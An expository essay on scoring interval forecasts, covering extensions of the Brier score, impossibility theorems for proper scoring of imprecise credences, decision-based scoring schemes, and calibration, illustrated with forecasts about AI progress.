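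The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack and a one-in-a-thousand risk after it imply a total risk of at least one in 100,000, which is ten times the one in a million that this person started with. Nobody could have found that mistake if the person had only said "very unlikely", so it supports Hickman's argument that giving numbers makes people accountable.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do good even if the risk is negligible. This amounts to using an interval, as Hickman notices when she asks what the range is. Suppose a restriction costs 1 unit and would halve the risk of losing 100. It is then worthwhile if the risk is above 2%, which is true at the AI experts' median of 3% but not at the forecasting experts' 0.38%. A measure that had the same effect but cost 0.1 would be worthwhile at both estimates. But if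 a policy has to be worthwhile even at zero risk, neither measure qualifies unless it has other benefits, however high the upper end of the range is. A reader's comment on the essay makes the natural objection that policies should also work if the risk is high.

Intervals are more informative than giving no numbers, but they make it easier to avoid being wrong. Wide ranges for all three of the first person's numbers would have hidden the contradiction. An interval of [0.45, 0.60] for A excludes 0.10 and 0.90, but a forecaster who gives [0.05, 0.95] excludes almost nothing and can claim to be responding to weak evidence. Forecasters with a reputation to protect have a motive to give such wide intervals, and readers can't easily tell whether they are doing so because the evidence is weak or because they don't want to be proved wrong. This is the most serious practical objection to imprecise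 AI forecasts, and meeting it requires a way of grading forecasts that penalizes unnecessary width.

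## Why ordinary scoring rules do not reward an honest interval

A scoring rule should give a forecaster who believes that the probability of A lies somewhere in [0.45, 0.60] a reason to report exactly that interval. The Brier score does this for single probabilities. A grader could apply it to an interval [l, u] by calculating the penalty at each end and combining the two, but the simple ways of combining them all give the forecaster a reason to report something other than what they believe.

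### Three extensions of the Brier score

A lenient grader could score only the end of the interval closer to the outcome. The penalty is then (1 − u)², from the upper end u, if the event happens, and l², from the lower end l, if it doesn't. Both penalties shrink as the interval widens, and a report of [0, 1] gets zero whatever happens. Forecasters therefore do best by reporting [0, 1], even if they know a great deal about the question.

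A strict grader could count only the end of the interval that did worse, so that the penalty is (1 − l)² if the event happens and u² if it doesn't. Any single number p inside the interval then does at least as well as the interval in both cases, because p is at least l, which makes (1 − p)² no larger than (1 − l)², and at most u, which makes p² no larger than u². If p lies strictly between the two ends, it does better in both cases.

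A third grader might average the two penalties. Write m for the midpoint and h for half the width, so that l = m − h and u = m + h. With y as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the average is

½(m − h − y)² + ½(m + h − y)² = (m − y)² + h².

The first term on the right is the midpoint's own Brier penalty. Reporting the midpoint instead of the interval therefore saves h² for certain.

| Report | Method | Penalty if A happens | Penalty if A does not happen |
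|---|---|---|---|
| [0.45, 0.60] | Better end | 0.1600 | 0.2025 |
| [0.45, 0.60] | Worse end | 0.3025 | 0.3600 |
| [0.45, 0.60] | Average | 0.2313 | 0.2813 |
| [0, 1] | Better end | 0 | 0 |
| 0.525 | Any of the three | 0.2256 | 0.2756 |

Under the average, the honest forecaster loses only 0.0056 by reporting the interval, but this happens every time. Switching to the logarithmic score changes the size of the penalties but not the three incentives.

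### Charging for width

Scoring an interval by its better end rewards intervals too much, and the other two methods penalize them too much, so a grader might use the better end and add a penalty for width. The penalty for [0.45, 0.60] must give both people who hold that interval and people who hold a single number a reason to report what they believe.

With a charge of 0.03, the interval's penalty is 0.1900 if A happens and 0.2325 if it doesn't. The penalties for reporting 0.52 are higher, at 0.2304 and 0.2704, so even someone who believes precisely 0.52 does better by reporting the interval. Raising the charge to 0.08 increases the interval's penalties to 0.2400 and 0.2825. Both are now higher than the penalties for 0.52, so someone who is unsure does better by reporting 0.52 than by reporting the interval.

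Only a charge of about 0.0692 avoids both problems. The interval's penalties are then 0.2292 and 0.2717, the same as for a single report of about 0.521. A forecaster who holds the interval therefore does no worse by reporting 0.521, and a grader who sees only the penalties can't tell which of the two was reported.

Asking for betting prices doesn't reliably produce honest intervals either, since dealers widen the gap between their buying and selling prices when they fear better-informed traders. *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, gives the extreme case of a bookmaker who thinks the opponent already knows the answer. The safe choice is to buy at $0 and sell at $1, which looks like the interval [0, 1] whatever the bookmaker believes.

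### Why no other formula will do

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) prove in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* that no other formula can succeed where these fail, given a natural definition of success. They call a score for credal sets proper if an honest report has at least as good an expected score as any other report under every distribution in the forecaster's set. It is strictly proper if the honest report is also strictly better under at least one of those distributions. They prove that a proper score must be constant, giving all reports the same result, so no strictly proper score exists.

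The proof compares forecasters with different beliefs. One forecaster knows nothing about A and holds the interval [0, 1]. Under a proper score, reporting [0, 1] must have an expected score at least as good as that of any other report, for every probability of A from 0 to 1. Since this includes 0 and 1, [0, 1] must score at least as well as any other report whether or not A happens.

Now consider someone who believes precisely 0.52. For this person, reporting 0.52 must have at least as good an expected score as reporting [0, 1]. But this person thinks A might or might not happen, so if [0, 1] scored better in either case, it would have the better expected score. The two reports must therefore score the same whether or not A happens.

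The same argument applies to the interval [0.45, 0.60]. It contains 0.52, so someone who holds it must expect, under 0.52, to score at least as well by reporting it as by reporting [0, 1]. Again the scores must be equal. The one exception is that a score could still penalize reports that gave the actual outcome no chance, but that doesn't distinguish one ordinary interval from another.

The proof relies on the fact that an imprecise forecaster can't rank all the possible reports. Under the Brier score, the report with the best expected score for each distribution in the credal set is that distribution's own probability of A. A report of 0.45 is better than one of 0.60 if that probability is below 0.525 and worse if it is above, and someone who holds [0.45, 0.60] has no view about which it is. A proper score would need a single report with the best expected score under every distribution in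 the set. But to keep precise forecasters honest, each distribution's own probability must also have the best expected score under that distribution, so the two reports must tie.

The definition requires the honest report to do well under every distribution separately. If the honest report only needs the best worst-case expectation, non-constant scores become possible. *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities* (Fröhlich and Williamson, 2024) constructs some from the decisions that a forecast leads to, but for each score it constructs, some credal set does no better than a single distribution.

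### What the earlier theorems assume

Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no strictly proper score meets four conditions: the forecast is an interval, its score is a real number, similar intervals get similar scores, and a forecaster with a precise belief maximizes the expected score.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, generalize the theorem and restate it as a conflict between six assumptions about belief and accuracy.

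| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Imprecision | A belief about an event can be a set of numbers, such as an interval |
| Quantifiability | The inaccuracy of a belief is a single number |
| Extensionality | Inaccuracy depends only on the belief and on whether the event happens |
| Continuity | Similar intervals are similarly inaccurate |
| Admissibility | Anyone who regards a belief as rational must say the same of any belief that is at least as accurate whatever happens |
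| Strict immodesty | A rational person regards only their own belief as rational |

"Rational" here means rational in terms of accuracy alone, and a lucky guess can be as accurate as a belief based on good evidence.

Suppose two different intervals, J and K, are equally inaccurate if A happens. One of them, say J, must be at least as accurate as the other if A doesn't happen, so J is at least as accurate as K whatever happens. By admissibility, a person who holds K must then regard J as rational too, which strict immodesty forbids. So no two intervals can have the same inaccuracy if A happens.

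Some different intervals must have the same inaccuracy. An interval's two ends can vary separately, so there are different routes from one interval to another. A person could go from [0.40, 0.50] to [0.50, 0.70] by raising the upper end first, passing through [0.40, 0.70], or by raising the lower end first, passing through the single point 0.50. Inaccuracy changes without jumps along both routes, so each route must pass through an interval whose inaccuracy is halfway between that of the start and that of the finish. These two intervals are different but have the same inaccuracy. Single numbers avoid the problem because there is only one direct route from 0.40 to 0.50.

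Giving up continuity is an unattractive way to avoid the theorem. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler show that a few jumps, for instance between precise and imprecise beliefs, would not be enough, because inaccuracy would have to jump somewhere in every neighbourhood of intervals, however small. Allowing infinite penalties would not avoid it either. The theorem extends from one event to any finite number of events. It also covers belief functions, so it still applies if a forecaster puts weights on sets of outcomes.

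In *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, Schoenfield (2017) proves, without assuming strict immodesty, that for every imprecise belief about a coin toss, some precise credence is at least as accurate however the coin lands. She measures accuracy from 0 to 1, with 1 the best, and makes three assumptions. The measure must agree with a plausible, continuous measure when beliefs are precise. It must also stay between 0 and 1 when beliefs are imprecise. Finally, if a belief consists only of genuine probabilities, no other belief may be more accurate in one case and at least as accurate in the rest.

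She first shows that some precise credence in heads is as accurate as the imprecise belief if the coin lands heads. One must exist because, as the precise credence goes from 0 to 1, its accuracy in that case also goes from 0 to 1 without jumps. If the two beliefs differed in accuracy on tails, one would be more accurate on tails and equally accurate on heads, which her last assumption rules out. They are therefore equally accurate in both cases, as [0.45, 0.60] and 0.521 were with the charge of 0.0692.

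Drawing on Schoenfield's work, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler prove a second theorem for single events. They replace strict immodesty with mild immodesty, which requires only that rational people regard their own belief as rational, though they may regard other beliefs as rational too. They also add some modest conditions, such as that adding numbers further from the truth than any already in a set can't make the set more accurate. Under these assumptions, the inaccuracy of any interval must equal that of some single number within it.

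That number depends on the measure. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler suggest the midpoint as one possibility, and it meets all their conditions. But it gives [0, 1] the same score as a precise 0.5, so, as they point out, it would be useless for finding out which of the two a forecaster believed.

### Whether imprecise beliefs are a mistake

Some philosophers conclude that imprecise credences serve no good purpose. Many who defend them, such as Joyce, also think that belief aims at accuracy and that every rule of rational belief must serve that aim. Joyce holds that someone who knows only that a coin's chance of heads lies between 0.05 and 0.95 ought to have a credal set that covers the whole range. Schoenfield replies that the accuracy view rules out such a duty, because some precise credence is never less accurate than the set. She also argues that people who hold this view and match their credences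 to known chances can't even permit imprecision in such cases. According to Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, Richard Pettigrew and Hannes Leitgeb take the impossibility result as a further reason to reject imprecision.

If [0.45, 0.60] and 0.521 are equally accurate whatever happens, accuracy gives a person no reason not to switch back and forth between them without new evidence. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, find this unacceptable and propose a different account of accuracy. On their account, moving from a precise belief to an imprecise one for no reason is always irrational, but moving the other way can be rational.

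Imprecision can still matter, because two beliefs with the same accuracy can lead to different actions. If a ticket that pays $1 if A is true sells for 50 cents, someone who believes 0.521 will buy it, while someone who holds [0.45, 0.60] may refuse to trade. Schoenfield's theorem also doesn't identify one precise credence that the person should have had instead, since the matching number is 0.521 under one measure and 0.525 under another. This second point matters little on a forecasting site, where the organizers publish the scoring rule and anyone can calculate the match.

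Defenders of imprecision have to reject at least one of the assumptions, and they disagree about which. Joyce rejects quantifiability. As Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler report his view, a single number can measure the inaccuracy of a belief only if the belief is itself a single probability function. They suggest that an interval might instead have a range of inaccuracies, one for each number in it. With Brier penalties, [0.45, 0.60] would have inaccuracies from 0.16 to 0.3025 if A happened. A report of 0.521 would have an inaccuracy of 0.2292, which falls within that range, so neither belief would be more accurate than the other.

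This avoids the theorem, but it would be a poor way to grade forecasts. A report of [0, 1] would receive the range from 0 to 1 as its score on every question, and nobody could ever show that it was worse than a more informative forecast. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler also object on philosophical grounds that Joyce would lose many arguments for obeying the rules of probability, because those arguments depend on numerical accuracy. They also think his reason for not measuring accuracy with single numbers applies to precise beliefs as well. For example, someone who firmly believes that Seattle is rainy and that Munich is in northern Germany is right about one city and wrong about the other, and how much each belief counts towards overall accuracy depends on that person's interests. Schoenfield adds that measuring accuracy without numbers would not rescue Joyce's claim about the coin.

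Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler themselves give up strict immodesty. In their view, imprecision reflects how good a person's evidence is, and two people can be equally accurate on very different evidence. In their example, Alison, a historian, knows that President Chester Arthur wore mutton chops. Bill believes it only because he thinks every nineteenth-century president did, so he is just as accurate as Alison on far worse evidence. Similarly, someone who has tossed a coin many times and found it fair may reasonably assign heads a probability of 0.5, while someone who has never seen it tossed may assign the interval [0, 1].

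This is the most convincing of the replies, because the usual arguments for imprecise credences start from the fact that evidence can be weak or conflicting, not from a claim of greater accuracy. It also fits *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence*, which finds a case for imprecision only under some measures of accuracy, combined with some rules for choosing between beliefs. A philosopher can give up strict immodesty and lose little, but a forecasting site that gives up strict propriety has to trust forecasters to report honestly.

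The philosopher Jason Konek rejects the demand that one scoring rule should suit everybody. He treats a belief as the set of bets a person would accept and compares it with an ideal set. If A happens, the ideal set contains every bet that doesn't lose money in that case. A person can fall short of the ideal by accepting losing bets or by declining winning ones. Someone with the interval [0.45, 0.60] who won't buy a bet on A at 50 cents avoids a loss if A fails to happen, but misses a gain if it does. How to weigh these two errors is a matter of attitude, so Konek asks only that every coherent belief have some scoring rule under which no other belief beats it.

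That explains why a cautious person might prefer an interval, but a forecasting site has to choose its rule before it knows what its forecasters believe. The programme is also incomplete. *Scoring imprecise forecasts* (2023), a poster on these rules, includes a "triviality result" credited to Van Camp. It shows that under certain conditions the function used to assess a bet in each outcome can depend only on what the bet pays in that outcome. Such functions can protect only a limited class of beliefs.

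### Asking which single numbers are acceptable

Seidenfeld and his colleagues also gave up quantifiability when eliciting beliefs. In their recent work with Schervish, they apply an ordinary strictly proper score, such as the Brier score, only to single-number reports. They ask which of these reports an imprecise forecaster would find acceptable. The answer can reveal the credal set without scoring an interval.

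Which reports are acceptable depends on the test. Isaac Levi's test accepts a report if it is the best one under at least one distribution in the credal set. Each distribution's best report is its own probability, so the acceptable reports are exactly the probabilities in the set. A weaker test accepts a report unless some other report is better under every distribution, so it also accepts any number that lies between two probabilities in the set. In an example from Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, a coin comes from a factory that makes only coins with a 1/4 or a 3/4 chance of heads. Levi's test accepts only 0.25 and 0.75, while the weaker test accepts everything from 0.25 to 0.75. Schervish and colleagues prove that both results hold for every strictly proper score.

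A forecaster might instead choose the report with the smallest worst-case expected penalty. Under the Brier score, a report of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.25 whatever happens, and this forecaster reports 0.5 if it lies within the interval, or otherwise the end nearest to it. For the factory's coin, the report would be 0.5, a probability that neither kind of coin has. If the AI forecaster answered a separate question about each scenario in this way, the reports would be 0.50 for A, 0.45 for B, 0.25 for C and 0.15 for D, which sum to 1.35. Another strictly proper score would change the report for A to 0.577, even though the forecaster's belief was the same.

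Levi's test therefore clearly connects an interval to ordinary scores, but it requires the forecaster to list every acceptable number. The score gives them no reason to do so, because the grader can penalize only the one number they submit. Someone who submits 0.52 has shown at most that 0.52 is acceptable. Their belief could be exactly 0.52, or any interval from a narrow one to [0, 1].

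## Scoring an interval by the decisions it leads to

No single outcome can show that an interval forecast such as [0.45, 0.60] was right or wrong, but people act on forecasts, and their actions turn out well or badly. Several recent proposals therefore specify in advance how someone will act on an imprecise forecast, then score the result.

Ordinary scores for single probabilities already judge a forecast by the decision it leads to. *Proper Calibeating* (2026), citing Leonard Savage, explains that a score is proper exactly when it equals the loss of some user who takes the action that would be best if the forecast were right. For the Brier score, the user's action is to name a number a, and the loss is (a − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A user who reads a forecast of 0.52 therefore names 0.52. A user who reads an interval, such as 0.45 to 0.60, needs a further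 rule for choosing an action, because the best action may differ between the two ends.

### Three ways to act on one interval

Suppose a software company has to decide in 2028 how to prepare for scenario A, the wide release of AI that beats top experts. If it expands, it gains 100 if A happens and loses 100 if A doesn't. If it retreats, the results are reversed. If it holds its position, it loses 2 either way.

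| Option | If A happens | If A does not happen | Expected value at 0.45 | Expected value at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand | 100 | −100 | −10 | 20 |
| Retreat | −100 | 100 | 10 | −20 |
| Hold | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

A cautious company maximizes its worst expected value. That is −10 for expanding, −20 for retreating and −2 for holding, so the company holds.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed averaging an option's worst and best expected values, with a weight of α on the worst. If α is 0.5, expanding is worth 5, retreating −5 and holding −2, so the company expands. It chooses to hold only if α is above about 0.73.

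Isaac Levi's rule keeps every option that is best under at least one member of the credal set. Expanding is best if the probability is above 0.5, and retreating is best if it is below. Holding is never best, because even at 0.5 it loses 2 while the other two options break even. Levi's rule therefore excludes the option that the cautious company takes, and it gives no way to choose between expanding and retreating. Bewley's rule keeps all three options, since none beats another under every member of the set. To score the result, a grader needs a rule that selects one action.

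### Fröhlich and Williamson's two worst cases

Fröhlich and Williamson assume that the user follows the worst-case rule, and they score a forecast by the loss from the user's action. If the company reads [0.45, 0.60] and holds, the forecast's score is a loss of 2 whether or not A happens.

To judge a forecast over many questions, they take a worst case again, scoring the forecast by its largest expected loss over the distributions that might generate the outcomes. For example, a coin's chance of heads might vary between 0.45 and 0.60 from one toss to the next. This range is a fact about the coin, so it would remain even if the forecaster knew everything about how the coin behaves.

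They prove two results about honesty. Weak propriety means that if a set P of distributions generates the data, no other report gives a lower worst-case expected loss than P, whatever the user's loss function. This follows almost by definition, because a user who reads P picks the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss over P. The honest report may still do worse than another under some members of P.

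Strong propriety means that for any report that really differs from P, P scores strictly better under some loss function. A single loss function may still give P and a wrong report the same score. For instance, the company holds after reading any interval that contains every value from 0.49 to 0.51, so [0.45, 0.60] and [0, 1] get the same score.

### When one number is enough

No single probability would lead the company to hold. At 0.52 it expands, which has a worst expected value of −10 over the interval, and at 0.48 it retreats, which has a worst expected value of −20. If the forecaster reports the interval, the company holds, with a loss of only 2. Fröhlich and Williamson prove that such cases can arise once a user has three or more actions to choose from.

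Small changes to the payoffs can make a precise forecast sufficient. If holding earned 5 instead of costing 2, the company would hold after reading any number between 0.475 and 0.525, so a report of 0.5 would serve it as well as the interval does. In Fröhlich and Williamson's general method, the forecaster looks among the distributions in the set and their mixtures for the one under which the user's best available action has the largest expected loss. If only one action is best under that distribution, the forecaster can report that distribution alone. When holding costs 2, the distribution is 0.5, where expanding and retreating tie, so the method doesn't apply.

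The recipe depends on the user's losses, which a forecaster may not know. Suppose a second reader would lose 100 if A happens and can buy full insurance for 55. Under the worst-case rule over [0.45, 0.60], this reader would insure, because the expected loss could be as high as 60. Given a single number instead, this reader would insure only if it were above 0.55, while the company that earns 5 by holding needs a number no higher than 0.525. Both readers can therefore reach the right decision from the interval, but not from any single number.

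This advantage can disappear when a grader adds up the results for many users. Imagine a group of traders who can each buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if A happens, or do nothing, with each trader facing a different price and the prices spread evenly from $0 to $1. Under the worst-case rule, traders who face prices below the interval [l, u] buy, those who face prices above it sell, and the rest do nothing. Their average gain is

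½ − ½[(l − y)² + (u − y)²].

The second term is the average of the Brier penalties at the two ends, which gives forecasters a reason to report the midpoint instead of the interval. If A happens, the traders gain an average of 0.269 from the interval [0.45, 0.60] and 0.274 from its midpoint, 0.525. If A doesn't happen, they gain 0.219 from the interval and 0.224 from the midpoint. The interval gives each trader the best possible worst case, but the worst case is a probability of 0.45 for buyers and 0.60 for sellers, and the probability can't be both. A grader who wants to reward honest intervals therefore has to protect each user against their own worst case, not just add up the gains.

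### An experiment on employment data

Fröhlich and Williamson tested their ideas on American survey data, using details such as age and marital status to predict whether a person has a job. They treated each of the 50 states as a separate distribution. California had 302,640 records and Wyoming only 4,552. For the imprecise forecast, they fitted a simple model (a logistic regression) to each state and reported all 50 predictions as a set. They compared this with precise models, some trained on the pooled data and others trained to do well in whichever state had the largest losses.

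The user in each test had to guess "job" or "no job". The loss was c for a wrong guess of "job" and 1 − c for a wrong guess of "no job". The scores below are average losses on new data in the worst state, so lower is better.

| Forecast | c = 0.1 | c = 0.3 | c = 0.7 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set of 50 state predictions | 0.0504 | 0.1267 | 0.1440 | 0.0609 |
| One model, pooled data | 0.0487 | 0.1120 | 0.1337 | 0.0709 |
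| One model, worst state, logarithmic score | 0.0476 | 0.1104 | 0.1331 | 0.0632 |
| One model, worst state, trained for the user's c | 0.0463 | 0.1050 | 0.1294 | 0.0579 |

Training a model for the user's own value of c helped. The model that Fröhlich and Williamson trained for c = 0.1 scored 0.0779 when the user had c = 0.9, about a third worse than the model trained for c = 0.9.

But the imprecise forecast was the worst of the four for three of the users. Even the general-purpose model trained with the logarithmic score, which also had no information about the user's costs, usually beat it. Fröhlich and Williamson call their way of building the set naive, and in some tests on other data the imprecise forecast did best. They also found that it did better on calibration, which is a separate goal.

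Honest intervals can also do badly for a deeper reason when a forecaster makes a separate forecast for each case. Fröhlich and Williamson describe two countries where getting caught in the rain without an umbrella means a loss of 0.9 and carrying one on a dry day means a loss of 0.1. In country A, 40% of days are cloudy, and it rains on 95% of cloudy days and 5% of sunny ones. In country B, 90% of days are cloudy, and it rains on 85% of cloudy days and 15% of sunny ones.

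A traveller who doesn't know which country they are in gets the interval [0.05, 0.15] on a sunny day. The worst expected loss is 0.135 without an umbrella and 0.095 with one, so a cautious traveller carries one, as they do on cloudy days. Over all days, always carrying an umbrella has an expected loss of 0.059 in country A and less in country B. Carrying one only on cloudy days has a worst expected loss of 0.029, about half as much. The daily intervals overstate the danger because sunny days with a 15% chance of rain occur only in country B, where sunny days are rare.

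The assumption about what generates the data is a more serious limitation for AI forecasts. If a single unknown distribution generates the outcomes, that distribution itself gets the best expected score under Fröhlich and Williamson's method, so a forecaster gets no credit for admitting that they don't know it. Fröhlich and Williamson suspect that earlier attempts to score this kind of ignorance ended in impossibility theorems for the same reason. The interval for A mostly expresses this ignorance, because the 2030s will happen only once and the chance of A can't vary from 0.45 to 0.60 across repetitions.

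### Drawing the weights by lot

Singh and colleagues address the forecaster's ignorance by giving the forecaster a stake in the decision. The decision maker first announces how they will turn a credal set into a choice. The forecaster then reports a set, the decision maker acts on it, and the forecaster receives a fixed fee plus a share of the resulting utility.

If forecasters apply the announced rule to their own beliefs, no report does better than an honest one, but others may do equally well. For example, if the decision maker always gives the two ends of an interval equal weight, reporting 0.525 leads to the same action and payment as reporting [0.45, 0.60]. Singh and colleagues call such a rule a dictatorship, a term from voting theory, because one distribution in the set determines every choice. They prove that no fixed rule can make honesty strictly best if the rule respects unanimity,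 meaning that it ranks one action above another whenever every distribution in the set does.

Their solution is to draw the weights by lot after the report. Suppose the decision maker's action is again to name a number a, at a cost of (a − y)². The weight λ on the upper end can be anything from 0 to 1, with equal chances, so after a report of [l, u] the decision maker names a = l + λ(u − l). A forecaster who holds [0.45, 0.60] applies the same weight to their own beliefs and gets p = 0.45 + 0.15λ. The expected penalty for that λ is

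(a − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term depends on the report. After an honest report, a and p are equal for every λ, so the first term is always zero. After a report of 0.525, it is zero only if λ happens to be 0.5. In general, if a report misses the true lower end by d₁ and the true upper end by d₂, the average extra penalty is

(d₁² + d₁d₂ + d₂²)/3,

which is zero only if d₁ and d₂ are both zero. On this way of calculating, honesty is strictly best.

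Singh and colleagues checked this in a simulation with a forecaster who believed [0.4, 0.6]. With a fixed weight of 0.5, reporting a precise 0.5 did as well as reporting [0.4, 0.6]. With a worst-case decision maker, several other intervals tied with the honest one. Only the random weights made the honest interval the unique best report.

Their proof requires every distribution to have a unique best action. It also relies on different distributions having different best actions. This second condition holds when the decision maker can name any number, but it cannot hold with a short list of options. For the company that can expand, retreat or hold, the reports [0.45, 0.60] and [0.40, 0.70] both give an average above 0.5 exactly when λ is above one third. The company takes the same action after either report, whatever the draw, and the forecaster gets the same payment.

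The distribution over weights must also have full support, so that the draw could land near any possible weighting. If the weight could only be 0.5, the scheme would reduce to the fixed average. Two different weights would be enough for a single interval, because they determine both ends, but sets of distributions over many outcomes have more corners to determine.

A more fundamental problem is whether forecasters should let the draw influence how they evaluate their own reports, since the draw contains no information about AI. If a forecaster instead considers the average penalty in each outcome, reporting the midpoint does better than reporting their true interval.

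| Report | Extra expected penalty, using the drawn weight for the forecaster's beliefs | Average penalty if A happens | Average penalty if A does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.45, 0.60] | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.2775 |
| 0.525 | 0.0019 | 0.2256 | 0.2756 |
| [0.40, 0.65] | 0.0008 | 0.2308 | 0.2808 |
| [0, 1] | 0.0608 | 0.3333 | 0.3333 |

Reporting 0.525 lowers the average penalty by 0.0019 whether or not A happens. It is therefore the better report under every probability in the forecaster's set, and a forecaster who thought only about the payment would choose it. The proof of honesty depends on the forecaster combining their beliefs with a different weight for each draw. Singh and colleagues defend this by saying that people with imprecise beliefs can't rank the possible reports without the decision maker's rule. But these forecasters can rank the two reports here, since 0.525 has the lower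 average penalty in both outcomes. The scheme may still work among forecasters who agree to adopt the decision maker's weights, but it doesn't give a self-interested forecaster a reason to be honest.

Paying a share of utility also has difficulties. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) shows that a rule that rewards honest reporting by people who maximize expected money may not do so for people who dislike risk. Suppose a forecaster is paid 1 minus the Brier penalty, and their utility is the square root of the payment. If they believe a probability is 0.60, they do best by reporting about 0.58, because a less extreme report reduces the difference between the good and bad results. Paying them the square of 1 minus the penalty would make honest reporting best again, but only for someone with exactly those preferences.

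The same paper points out that a proper rule may still offer too little reward to make research worthwhile. This matters for intervals because, even by Singh and colleagues' calculation, working out the honest ends of an interval instead of reporting its midpoint is worth only 0.0019 of a unit times the forecaster's share.

### Konek's scores

Jason Konek put Hurwicz's weights into the score itself. Konek (2019), in *IP Scoring Rules*, urged researchers to continue developing such scores despite the impossibility results. In the simplest version, the penalty for a credal set is

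β × smallest penalty of any member + (1 − β) × largest penalty of any member.

The smallest penalty is low if the set includes an accurate probability, and the largest is low if the set excludes inaccurate ones. A higher β puts more weight on the smallest penalty, so it favours wider sets. With Brier penalties and β = 0.7, the interval [0.45, 0.60] gets 0.203 if A happens and 0.250 if it doesn't. Both penalties are lower than those for a precise 0.525, which gets 0.226 and 0.276, and for [0, 1], which gets 0.30 either way.

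However, this method can encourage people to report intervals that don't match their beliefs. Someone whose probability is precisely 0.52 would expect a penalty of 0.250 for reporting 0.52 but only 0.210 for reporting [0.32, 0.72]. The ends of that interval come from multiplying and dividing the odds of 0.52 by β/(1 − β), here 7/3, so its width depends on the grader's choice of β and doesn't reflect the evidence. A forecaster who minimizes the worst expected penalty would report [0.30, 0.70] whether they believed [0.45, 0.60] or [0.10, 0.90].

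*Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts* (Konek, 2023) scores beliefs represented as sets of bets by averaging the errors of accepting bad bets and declining good ones. Konek also wants any set of bets that no rival beats under such a score to be coherent. His purpose was to justify imprecise beliefs by their accuracy, rather than to find one score under which every forecaster would report honestly.

The measures in Chau and colleagues' work on capacities aren't designed to reward honesty either. One of them measures how imprecise a forecast is by comparing its lower and upper probabilities. For a single event, its simplest form is the width of the interval, which is 0.15 for A. A grader could publish the width beside a score, but readers couldn't tell from it whether that much imprecision was justified.

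### A question about AI in 2030

To apply any of the decision-based scores to scenario A, someone first has to name the decision maker. A forecasting site has thousands of readers with different interests, and adding their gains together can favour a single number over an honest interval, as in the traders' example. A ministry that commissions its own forecast is a better candidate, because it can state its options and commit to a rule. But committing to Singh and colleagues' lottery would be awkward, because a minister would have to explain that a random draw decided whether the government acted on 0.46 or 0.59.

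A ministry could also ask several people for precise forecasts and handle the imprecision itself. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) studies a decision maker who sees several calibrated forecasts, and it judges each decision rule by how well it performs under the worst probabilities consistent with all of them. This approach avoids paying anyone for an interval, but it needs forecasters known to be calibrated on the question, and nobody has shown such calibration for a transition that happens once.

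The ministry would then have to publish a utility for every action in every scenario. Graders usually avoid this work. *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* (2025) observes that people nearly always use one of a few standard scores, and that there is little research on how to choose among them. For AI in 2030, the ministry would have to state how much worse a war over chip factories would be than a stall in technical progress. If it published false utilities because the true ones were embarrassing, it would reward forecasts for supporting the wrong decisions.

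The ministry's decision may also change the outcome. Suppose an honest forecast would lead the ministry to do nothing, so that A has a probability of 0.5 and the forecaster's expected Brier penalty is 0.25. A false forecast of 0.2 would lead the ministry to restrict the release of new models, lowering the probability of A to 0.1. The expected penalty would then be (0.2 − 0.1)² + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.10, so the forecaster gains by lying. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proves that a score fails to reward correct forecasts under conditions like these. Paying the forecaster a share of the ministry's utility removes this particular motive, because a more predictable outcome then earns the forecaster nothing unless it is also better for the ministry.

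Even then, the ministry observes only the results of the action it took. If it restricts releases in 2028, it cannot learn from any outcome in 2030 whether the expert was right about what would have happened without the restrictions. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies how to pay an expert who recommends an action and predicts its results when the decision-maker always follows the advice.

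A grader also learns very little from a single question. If A happens, a forecaster who said 0.52 and led the company to expand is credited with a gain of 100, while one who said [0.45, 0.60] and led it to hold is assigned a loss of 2. If A doesn't happen, the first forecaster is assigned a loss of 100. The company's stakes determine the size of these gains and losses, and most of the difference between the two forecasters' scores on any one question is luck.

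Finally, the outcome may be something that nobody listed. These scores depend only on the action taken and its payoff, so, unlike the logarithmic score, they stay finite in that case if someone has stated a payoff for D. The company's table happens to give one for expanding, because it lists a loss of 100 for that action under every outcome other than A.

Suppose a war destroys the chip factories and expanding leads to a loss of 500. If the grader uses the published loss of 100, the score no longer measures the consequences of the forecast. If the grader uses 500, they judge the forecaster by a payoff that the forecaster couldn't take into account. Listing D in advance with a loss of 500 solves this problem, but only if somebody has thought of the war. With that loss included, the worst expected value of expanding over the full credal set falls from −10 to −70.

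Even so, the cautious company holds in both cases and loses 2 whatever happens. A forecaster who allowed D a probability of up to 0.15 gets the same score as one who never considered it, if both forecasts led the company to hold.

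## Comparing interval forecasts with calibrated single numbers

Checking calibration requires only a record of forecasts and results, whereas decision-based scores require a user with known payoffs. Calibration also extends easily from single numbers to intervals. For example, a forecaster's interval of [0.20, 0.30] is calibrated if between 20% and 30% of all the events given that interval happened.

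The test is far too easy for a vague forecaster to pass. The share of events that happen always lies between 0 and 1, so someone who answers [0, 1] to every question always passes. More generally, widening an interval can never turn a pass into a fail.

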